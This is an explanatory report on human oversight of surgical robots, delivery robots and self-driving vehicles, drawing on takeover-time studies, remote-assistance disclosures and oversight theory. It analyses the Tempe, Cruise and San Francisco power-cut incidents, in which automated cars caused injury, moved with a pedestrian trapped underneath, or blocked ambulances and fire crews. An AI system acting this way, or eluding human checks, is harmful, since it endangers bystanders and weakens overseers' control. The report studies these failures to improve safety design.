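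General-purpose surgical models have had mixed results. *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) shows one such model, GR00T-H, completing a suturing exercise from picking up the needle to tying the knot. When Yee and colleagues adapted GR00T-H to their simulated appendix operation, it never closed an instrument on the tissue. However, they ran it without the phase information that their own policy received.

Supervisors would also benefit from an alarm when a learned policy starts to fail. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on successful runs to learn how the camera image normally changes after each command. An unusual change triggers the alarm. In simulations and bench tests, the main version caught 95.6% of failures and gave false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. If each step of a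 17-step operation independently had that false-alarm rate, about a third of faultless operations would trigger an alarm.

On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. Waiting for the surgeon to react would lengthen that delay, so the alarm should pause the robot automatically where a safe pause is possible.

### Delivery robots and bystanders

A visitor who meets a delivery robot in a hospital corridor has had no training and may not know who runs it. The visitor can rely only on the robot's lights, projected arrows and spoken warnings to tell what it will do. At 0.8 m/s, the robot travels 1.6 metres in the two seconds the visitor might need to find and press a stop button. Its sensors must therefore trigger most stops, with a pressure-sensitive bumper as a backup. The button is for hazards the sensors miss, such as a trailing drip line.

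Anyone, including someone in a wheelchair, should be able to use the robot's stop button without a password. Only staff should restart the robot, because a visitor cannot know whether the route is safe. Bystanders should also be able to release the brakes, but the drug drawers must stay locked when they do. If the wireless network fails, the robot must still be able to brake, and it should preferably move clear of doors and fire exits before it waits for help.

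*RoboAssist* (2026), a design for a humanoid that fetches and hands over objects in an operating theatre, distinguishes temporary pauses from emergency stops. The robot slows down near the surgeon and backs away if someone moves unexpectedly during a handover. After a pause, it can resume by itself once its monitoring software classifies the situation as safe, but an emergency stop lasts until an external signal clears it. The same distinction would suit a delivery robot, which could continue by itself after a patient has walked past but should wait for a member of staff if the patient pressed the emergency stop button.

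## Handing a vehicle back to its driver, and helping it from a distance

A surgeon who supervises a robot is usually watching the patient when something goes wrong. The driver of a Level 3 car may be reading and has to work out what is happening on the road before taking over. When a driverless taxi's software has low confidence, it sends a question to office staff, who may be thousands of kilometres away.

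### A transition demand, second by second

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway when its software detects that the lane markings end at roadworks. The car issues a transition demand to the driver, who is typing on a phone. The driver's times below are illustrative, but the four-second and ten-second points come from UN Regulation No. 157.

| Time | Car | Driver |
|---|---|---|
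| 0 s | Sounds a chime and displays a message | Is typing |
| 0.8 s | Keeps driving | Looks up from the phone |
| 2.5 s | Keeps driving | Has put the phone down and holds the wheel |
| 3.2 s | Releases control | Starts to brake |
| 4 s | Would have made the warning more insistent if the driver had not responded | Checks the mirrors |
| 6 s | Is under manual control | Notices a van alongside |
| 10 s | Could have begun to stop itself if nobody had responded | Changes lane behind the van |

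Takeover time is the interval from the warning to the driver's first steering or braking input. In this example it is 3.2 seconds, during which the car covers 89 metres. The driver does not notice the van until almost three seconds later.

### How long drivers take

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. They collected 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The lowest was 0.69 seconds, and the highest was 19.79 seconds, from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

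To see what makes drivers slower or faster, the researchers compared conditions within the same study:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| Driver holds a device | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes are closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic is present* | +0.49 s |
| Driver does a visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
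| Car issues a request, rather than leaving the driver to notice the problem | −0.58 s |
| Driver has already taken over once in the experiment | −1.00 s |
| Request uses sound or vibration, rather than only a visual signal* | −1.41 s |

(An asterisk marks results from five or fewer studies.)

Drivers given more time take longer to take over, probably because they use the extra time rather than because they are less able. An earlier review cited by Zhang and colleagues linked longer time budgets to slower but better takeovers. It considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, while another review judged ten seconds adequate.

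The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds describes differences between group averages, and individual drivers vary more than that. Martens and Zhang (2020), two members of the team, warn in their lecture slides *Transition from automated to manual driving* that some participants could have taken much longer than the averages and that collisions come from these outliers. They add that the analysis covered how fast people took over but not how well.

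Slow drivers matter even when they are few. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and follow a log-normal distribution, which often fits reaction times and has a long tail of slow responses. About 1 driver in 370 would then need more than ten seconds. If a manufacturer's cars issued 10,000 transition demands a day, about 27 drivers a day would take longer than that, and their cars would have to stop themselves.

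Real drivers may well be slower than the participants in these studies. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. People in a simulator expect something to happen, and they were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first, whereas the owner of a Level 3 car might go months between takeover demands. More realistic simulators did not produce significantly different times, which is somewhat reassuring, but the analysis grouped real cars with moving-platform simulators.

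The results also suggest that a driver-monitoring camera could usefully detect closed eyes and a phone in the hand, each of which adds more than a second to takeover time. The car could then warn the driver earlier or tell them to put the phone down. The meta-analysis *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, which covers 42 papers, divides the demands of such tasks into visual, auditory, motoric and mental ones. A camera can detect many visual and manual tasks, but some distractions are harder to see, and a driver who is looking at the road while thinking about a phone call may appear ready.

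### The Tempe crash

A camera also achieves little if nobody acts on what it records. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and two cameras. The sequence below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

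| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looks down towards a phone that is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 s | The software detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle, then at various points as an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 1.2 s | The software determines that a collision is imminent and relies on the operator to respond |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
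| 0.02 s | The operator begins to steer |
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The software never correctly predicted the woman's path. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard if braking could only soften the impact and not prevent it. Braking at 6 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact would, by a rough calculation, have cut the car's speed from 63 km/h to under 30 km/h by the time it reached her. The design left the operator 1.2 seconds to take over, less than half the average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues later reported.

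An operator watching the road would not have needed the software's conclusion. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it ruled out fatigue, inexperience and intoxication as factors. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

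Oversight failed in the company as well as in the car. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and managers rarely checked the inward-facing camera's recordings to see whether operators were watching the road. Uber also weakened control unnecessarily by switching off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software drove. Explainability was the smallest failure, at least for the investigators, who could follow the software's changing classifications in the recorded data. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back, monitored operators' attention in real time and made the Volvo's safety systems available again.

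### Remote driving and remote assistance

When nobody in the vehicle can take over, staff elsewhere can help in two ways, which California's rules distinguish. They can drive the vehicle over a wireless link, called remote driving, or provide remote assistance while the vehicle's software still drives.

How dangerous a delay is depends largely on whether the remote person is driving the car or only advising it. If video takes 300 milliseconds to reach a remote driver, a car at 50 km/h is already more than four metres ahead of where the driver sees it. A remote assistant watching equally delayed video can still give bad advice, but the car continues to check for people with its own sensors, and its software can brake.

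In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven American companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its design does not allow anyone to control steering, braking or acceleration remotely. This also prevents an intruder who breaks into the network from controlling them. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox also say that their remote staff do not drive the vehicles.

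Unlike the other companies, Tesla lets remote operators take direct control as a last resort, according to its letter, but only from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla argues that this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services. Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo had never used the tool outside training when it wrote to the senator.

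Tesla's argument has some merit, because a ban on remote driving leaves a stuck car in the road until someone reaches it. But a remote driver depends on a video link and may miss a child or a kerb, which is presumably why Tesla limits the speed and checks the connection first.

### One request, from the car to the answer

Motional's letter gives the example of a robotaxi that meets unusual traffic controls in a pick-up area. Combined with what Waymo discloses about its own system, it shows how a request normally proceeds:

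1. The car recognises that it is unsure, comes to a safe stop and sends a request with a description of the situation and a proposed plan.
2. The company's software assigns the request to a free agent. At Waymo, the agent must hold a certificate for that type of request.
3. The agent looks at the camera images and approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round the blockage.
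4. The car checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if its software judges it safe.
5. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

If the agent cannot solve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to fetch it. If the connection fails, the car is supposed to reach a safe state by itself.

Waymo says in its letter that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds". Transmission accounts for very little of that time. If an agent in the United States takes eight seconds to study the scene and answer, Waymo's typical delay of 150 milliseconds each way adds 0.3 seconds. For an agent in the Philippines, the delay of 250 milliseconds each way would add 0.5 seconds. A request can spend far longer than either of these delays waiting for a free agent.

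Waymo also says that its cars resolve the great majority of their requests before an agent replies, so a late answer to these does little harm. Delay is dangerous when the car does not resolve a request on its own, because it stands still until somebody responds.

The companies all say their vehicles reject unsafe advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the replies, gives a counterexample from an NTSB investigation. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, so human oversight introduced the error or at least failed to correct it. A car can use its own sensors to check a suggested path for obstacles, but when it needs a person to identify something its software cannot, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

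### What the companies disclose

The replies differ most in how much they reveal. The delays below come from the letters and later correspondence with Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

| Company | Location of remote staff | Delay in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from car to agent; 80 ms back |
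| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median 150 ms in the US; 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Waymo was the only company to disclose how many remote assistance agents it has on duty, about 70 at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. Around half of its agents are in the Philippines. Agents in the United States handle collisions and contact with the police.

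Shift lengths also vary. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work just under seven hours, excluding breaks, and take a ten-minute break in every 75 minutes.

The senator's report criticises Waymo for the extra delay in communicating with agents in the Philippines and for employing agents without American driving licences. The first complaint seems weak, since a tenth of a second matters little in an exchange that lasts several seconds and leaves the driving to the car. The lack of licences is more serious, because an agent who has never driven near American school buses might not know what their signals mean, although Waymo says it trains its overseas staff in local road rules. The report does not establish where the agent in the school-bus case worked.

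None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles ask for help. Motional came closest, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and, more recently, about 6%. Without the total number of interactions, these percentages show that the work has changed but not that there is less of it. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen substantially, and argues that the raw number would mislead because so many requests need no answer. That objection is fair if the number is used to measure autonomy, but a city still needs it to judge whether the company has enough staff.

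Waymo's staffing sets a rough limit on how often its vehicles can get help. If every answer took a minute and all 70 agents worked without a pause, they could answer 4,200 requests an hour, or 1.4 for each of 3,000 vehicles. Their normal workload must be well below that, or vehicles would constantly be waiting.

### How many assistants a fleet needs

The average number of busy assistants is

B = N × r × s

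where N is the number of vehicles, r is how often each one asks and s is how long an answer takes. If 3,000 vehicles each ask once every two hours and each request takes one minute, the company receives 1,500 requests an hour. They require 1,500 minutes of work, so 25 assistants are busy on average.

A company needs more than 25 assistants because requests do not arrive evenly. If vehicles need help independently of one another, the number of assistants needed at any moment usually stays within about ten of the average, so 40 would nearly always be enough. This independence allows a small team to serve a large fleet.

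During a power cut, requests are no longer independent, because hundreds of cars have the same problem at once. If requests rise tenfold, the company needs 250 assistants. With only 70, it can answer 70 requests a minute while up to 250 new ones arrive.

The queue eventually stops growing because a waiting car cannot make another request. If the surge lasts, each of the 3,000 cars gets help about every 43 minutes (3,000 ÷ 70). It spends 12 of those minutes driving, one being helped and 30 waiting. More than 2,000 cars would be stopped in the road at any time.

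Hiring 250 people for a rare surge would be expensive. A company could instead shorten the answers, let cars settle more questions themselves, or have one person tell every car in a district that the power is out. It could also withdraw its cars before the queue builds up, if somebody notices in time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Three days later, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but had sometimes sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. The company had introduced this check as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

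Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. Some signals were out by noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed the usual level, and answers slowed. Cars at dark junctions waited for confirmation, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area at some point and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that the count includes stops for ordinary congestion and other causes, so it overstates the number of cars stuck at dark signals.

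A modest amount of work could cause this if many requests arrived at once. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute answer, they would have taken about 117 hours in total, enough to occupy 11 assistants over the 11-hour period. But if half of the requests had come in a single hour, they would have occupied 58 assistants. With 25 more helping the rest of the fleet, Waymo would have needed 83, more than the 70 or so it reported having on duty two months later. The real numbers could be quite different, and not every assistant can take every type of request.

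The cars generally recognised that the signals were dark, so explanation was not the main problem. Control failed because a car's permission to move depended on a queue that had stopped working. Oversight failed at the level of the fleet. Each assistant could see only one car at a time, and the company suspended the service almost an hour after the surge began. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Helping each car separately does not ensure that the cars are freed in that order.

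Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request help less often. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check at junctions where the software had low confidence. The fix is also specific to power cuts. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which the cars need to request help. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, says regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

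### Blocked emergency crews

The city's own account shows what the stopped cars did to the emergency services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists three cases from fire department records:

- At about 2.20 p.m. firefighters reached the burning substation and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. They had to move it to make room for other units.
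- A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance that dispatchers had sent out at 5.14 p.m. Staff called Waymo's hotline at 5.28 p.m. and again at 5.55 p.m. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A fire crew on its way to a building fire found a street fully blocked at around 5.40 p.m. A dispatcher who called the hotline was still on hold at 5.53 p.m., 21 minutes after the city had first told companies to avoid the area.

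The first case happened more than two and a half hours before the surge, so the backlog cannot have caused it. In the other two, delays on Waymo's hotline made matters worse. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold, including one call of 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo later told city supervisors that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline. The people who most urgently needed to control the cars therefore depended on an operation that was already overloaded.

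SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving automated vehicles on the afternoon and evening of San Francisco's December power outage, compared with six the Saturday before. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. These records probably miss some cases, because crews had more pressing work than documenting robotaxis. SFMTA also cautions that it cannot always separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency staff had moved, while the city found at least four. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* cites officials who said people had to move more than 60 cars by hand.

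By August 2023, before the outage, California's regulators had evidence of more than 50 cases in which driverless vehicles drove over fire hoses, entered emergency scenes or otherwise got in the way of crews. A firefighter who needs to move a stopped robotaxi first tries hand signals, then speaks to the company through the car's external microphone. If remote staff cannot move the car, they may release it so that the firefighter can drive it away. Each step is reasonable, but together they take a firefighter away from the fire. SFCTA reports that city officials and Waymo now agree that companies rely too much on emergency workers to move stopped vehicles.

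Hand signals are the quickest form of control for someone outside the car, but they do not always work. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 because they could fail to stay stopped for police hand signals and had entered closed motorway lanes. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes one car that tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. California had by then barred the cars from its motorways, and Waymo paused motorway driving across the country. It had offered motorway driving in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

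In these cases the officer was present, watching and entitled to give orders, so human oversight was in place. Control failed because the car did not reliably recognise the order or keep following it. Remote assistance would help only if the software detected that it had misinterpreted the officer and requested it.

Such failures become more serious as the fleet grows. At the illustrative rate of one request per vehicle every two hours, 4,488 vehicles would keep 37 assistants busy instead of 25, and a tenfold surge in requests would need 374.

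### The Cruise crash

A vehicle can also do harm by moving when it should stay still. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which the taxi was supposed to pull over, so it drove about six metres towards the kerb with the woman trapped underneath. She suffered severe injuries.

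Pulling over is often the right choice after a minor bump in a fast lane, but here the car needed to stay where it was. It moved for only a few seconds, so a remote assistant had almost no chance to understand the scene and stop the car. The software was therefore in full control, and it had misidentified what had just happened to the car.

Cruise's recordings of the crash contained the facts that regulators needed, but its staff did not point them out. In their first meetings with officials, they did not mention the dragging and relied on a video to show it, but poor connections prevented some officials from seeing it clearly. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month, and federal authorities eventually fined it over its reports of the crash.

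Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that its cars pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a remote assistant confirms it. The company sends the alert to staff within about a tenth of a second, but a person needs several seconds to look at the scene and respond. Whether the car stays still with someone underneath it depends on what its sensors and software can detect.

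## Human oversight, what makes it effective and how well people do it

Assigning someone to watch a robot does not necessarily make it safer. After a collision, for instance, a Waymo car may move while the company's staff are still working out what happened. A useful definition of human oversight has to distinguish between a person merely being present and supervision that prevents harm.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence its behaviour or effects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* adds that oversight must be deliberate, meaning that an organisation gives particular people the job and trains them for it. A nurse who happens to notice a stuck delivery robot is therefore not overseeing it, even if she is very helpful. The paper judges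 oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

### Forms of oversight

The European Commission listed several forms of oversight in a 2020 policy paper, before it proposed the AI Act. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, describe four of them, which apply to robots as follows:

| Form | Surgical robot | Driverless taxi | Main weakness |
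|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action first | A surgeon approves each cutting plan | A remote assistant confirms that the taxi may cross a dark junction | The machine has to wait for the person |
| Watch and intervene | A surgeon watches the cutter and can stop it | A test operator sits behind the wheel | Attention lapses, and there may be too little time |
| Set limits in advance | The saw cannot leave a planned region | The taxi stays within a mapped area | The limits cover only hazards that someone foresaw |
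| Review afterwards | Surgeons study recordings of past operations | Engineers study past stops and collisions | The review comes too late for anyone already hurt |

The first two forms require a person to keep pace with the machine. A company with thousands of vehicles cannot afford the staff to do that for every manoeuvre, so it relies mainly on limits and later review, and has a person approve a manoeuvre only when the software's confidence is low.

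*Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes real-time overseers, who correct single outputs, from systemic overseers, who look for patterns across many cases and can change the system. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's assistants acted as real-time overseers, but the growing queue was a problem for systemic overseers to solve.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

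According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a difference to the risk. A stop button that does not work gives only the appearance of this power.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a remedy. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide what to do and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted lacks this, and so does someone whose job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. The researchers' own example is a person who supervises a fleet of autonomous vehicles.
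- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, and has no conflicting interest that gets in the way.

The researchers also define moral responsibility as the first three conditions together, so an effective overseer is someone who is morally responsible for reducing the risk and wants to do so. They do not specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the machine and the setting.

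Some obvious ways to improve oversight can backfire. People who have to justify their decisions may pay closer attention, but if they must file a report after every override, they may accept a doubtful output instead. If a surgeon sketched a cutting plan before seeing the robot's, the robot's plan would be less likely to bias the surgeon's judgement, but people tend to like systems less when they have to think through the case first.

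### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

A second account of oversight comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave the term a philosophical basis and extended it to self-driving cars. They argue that a system is under such control only if it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing.

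Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, and would behave differently if either were different. The paper's example is software that correctly sorted photographs of wolves and huskies by checking for snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the animal. A surgical network that recognises a bile duct by the instrument usually beside it would fail in the same way, even if its test results were good.

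Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets both conditions. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

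Neither condition requires a person to watch the machine as it operates. A driverless taxi could meet both if it reliably obeyed traffic law and its developers understood its limits and accepted responsibility for them. Designers can also change the surroundings instead of the machine, for example by giving automated vehicles their own lanes, away from cyclists.

Tracking is difficult because someone must decide whose reasons count. A passenger who is late, a cyclist and a fire crew may want different things from the same taxi. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this is a moral choice that their definition cannot settle. For cars, they suggest tracking traffic law and some of the unwritten conventions of the road. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends.

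### A surgeon and a remote assistant

The two accounts can be applied to a surgeon who supervises a bone-milling robot and to a remote assistant who answers requests from driverless taxis:

| Condition | Surgeon | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can reject the plan, stop the cutter and finish by hand | Can approve or suggest a manoeuvre, which the car may refuse |
| Epistemic access | Sees the bone and the plan, but may not notice a knocked tracking marker | Sees camera images of a scene that began before the request arrived |
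| Self-control | Usually alert, but perhaps less so at the end of a long day | At risk from long shifts and repetitive requests |
| Fitting intentions | Wants a good result, but may also want to finish on time | Wants a safe journey, but may also want to shorten the queue |
| Tracking | The robot should stop if the leg moves, because the surgeon would want it to | The car should give way to a fire engine, as the law and the public expect |
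| Tracing | The surgeon or an engineer must understand the robot's limits and accept responsibility for the result | Someone at the company must do the same for the car and the assistant together |

The surgeon meets the first four conditions much better while reviewing a plan than while the robot cuts. If a tool is 0.4 seconds away from reaching a blood vessel, the surgeon has no causal power over that movement, even with a foot on the stop pedal.

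The assistant's main weakness is a lack of knowledge. When a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus, the assistant could have kept the car waiting but gave it incorrect information. Tracing may also fail here, in the way Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, if assistants assume that the car will reject unsafe advice while its developers assume that assistants will recognise what the software cannot. Nobody would then both understand the combined system and feel responsible for it.

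### When supervision adds errors

An overseer can reduce errors by correcting the machine when it is wrong, or add errors by overriding it when it is right. Suppose that the machine errs in a proportion e of cases, that the supervisor catches a proportion c of those errors, and that the supervisor wrongly overrides a proportion f of correct actions. If every wrong override causes an error, the error rate with supervision is

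e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose a machine errs in 1% of cases, and its supervisor catches 60% of the errors but wrongly overrides 1% of correct actions. In 10,000 actions, the results are:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 9,900 | 100 |
| Overrides by the supervisor | 99 | 60 |
| Errors that remain or result | 99 | 40 |

The supervisor corrects the machine's errors in 0.60% of cases but introduces new errors in 0.99%, so the error rate rises from 1% to 1.39%. Although the supervisor accepts 99% of the machine's correct decisions, most overrides are mistakes because the machine is so rarely wrong.

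This supervisor improves the results only if the machine's error rate is above f/(c + f), which is about 1.6%. The supervisor would reduce a 5% error rate to 2.95% but raise a 0.1% error rate to 1.04%. A supervisor who helped with an early version of a robot could therefore do harm once several software updates have made the robot more accurate, even if the supervisor is just as careful as before.

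The calculation assumes that a wrong override is as harmful as a missed error, which is often untrue. When the supervisor of the kidney robot tested by Kilmer and colleagues rejected a good plan, the robot took another image and the operation lasted a little longer. If only one wrong override in ten causes an error, wrong overrides add 0.1 percentage points for the machine that errs in 1% of cases, and the total error rate falls to 0.5%. Supervision is therefore most useful for robots that can pause safely. It is riskier for a car on a motorway, where an unnecessary stop can cause a collision.

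The supervisor could also review only the cases that the machine flags as uncertain. Sterz and colleagues include this approach among their aids to oversight. Suppose the machine flags 200 of its 10,000 actions, including 50 of its 100 errors. The same supervisor would catch 30 of those 50 errors and wrongly override one or two correct actions, leaving an error rate of about 0.7%. Remote assistance for taxis works roughly this way. The weakness is that nobody reviews the other 50 errors, because the machine assigned them high confidence.

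### How people and AI perform together

Experiments suggest that human supervision of good machines often reduces accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 100 experimental studies that reported more than 300 effects. On average, people and AI together performed slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a difference of −0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

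Combinations of people and AI did better than the better partner alone when the people outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI outperformed the people. Someone who is better at a task than the machine can presumably tell more easily when the machine is wrong. This matters for robots because hospitals and taxi companies mostly want machines that are at least as good as people, and the experiments found losses when the AI was better.

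Comparing a team with the better of the person and the AI working alone sets a demanding standard. A team can fall short of it and still do better than the person alone, as radiologists did in Spitzer and colleagues' trial when they saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning. The results also varied greatly between studies, so the average is a poor guide to how well people will work with any particular robot.

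Direct evidence on robots is lacking. Kilmer and colleagues' kidney robot and Yee and colleagues' policy for operating on rabbits both had human supervisors in their 2026 trials. Neither team tested the same system without supervision, so the experiments do not show how much oversight contributed to the success.

### Attention and checking

People find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens. For *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

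People are worse at noticing automation failures when the automation's reliability is constant. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people carry out several flying tasks in a simulator while automation monitored the engines. Participants noticed only about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. This is an awkward result for manufacturers, who can hardly make a robot less consistent to keep its supervisor attentive.

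Working conditions can weaken attention further. *Keeping an Eye on AI* points to productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. Remote assistants would face this problem if a company judged them mainly by how many requests they answered.

Training only partly improves human oversight. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered a machine's errors during training became better at spotting them later. However, other research shows that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

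People who are alert and check carefully can still miss errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined how 36 participants oversaw AI agents that wrote software. The participants tested the code and looked at its results, but none did the particular check that could have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied considerably.

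A surgeon could make the same mistake with a milling robot. Touching a known point on the bone with the tracked pointer would reveal that a tracking marker had been knocked out of place, but checking the screen, the cutter and the warning lights would not. Telling overseers which check exposes which fault may therefore work better than telling them to be careful.

How much human review a system needs can be hard to predict from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A hospital choosing between two robots with similar success rates could find that one needs more of its surgeons' time.

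### Loss of skill

An overseer may also have to take over a task that they now rarely do. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the video while a doctor examines the bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

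Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards they found at least one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall is worrying because the doctors were experienced.

However, the study did not assign patients at random, so different patients or a busier schedule could explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when working without the AI, which would be easier to reverse.

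A similar decline would matter more in robotic surgery, where the surgeon has to finish by hand if the robot fails. The failure could happen at the hardest moment of an operation, when the surgeon has not done the whole procedure manually for months. Hospitals could schedule regular manual operations or simulator sessions, although patients might object to a manual operation if the robot gives better results.

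### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that laws that rely on human supervision may do harm if people often supervise machines badly. The paper is about software that governments use for decisions such as criminal sentencing and child protection. Of the 41 policy documents Green reviewed, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

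Green finds two flaws in policies that require human oversight of algorithms. First, most research suggests that people cannot provide the protection the policies promise, because they accept wrong advice and often override good advice. Second, the promise of oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable. Officials who doubt an algorithm's accuracy can approve it anyway because a person will make the final decision.

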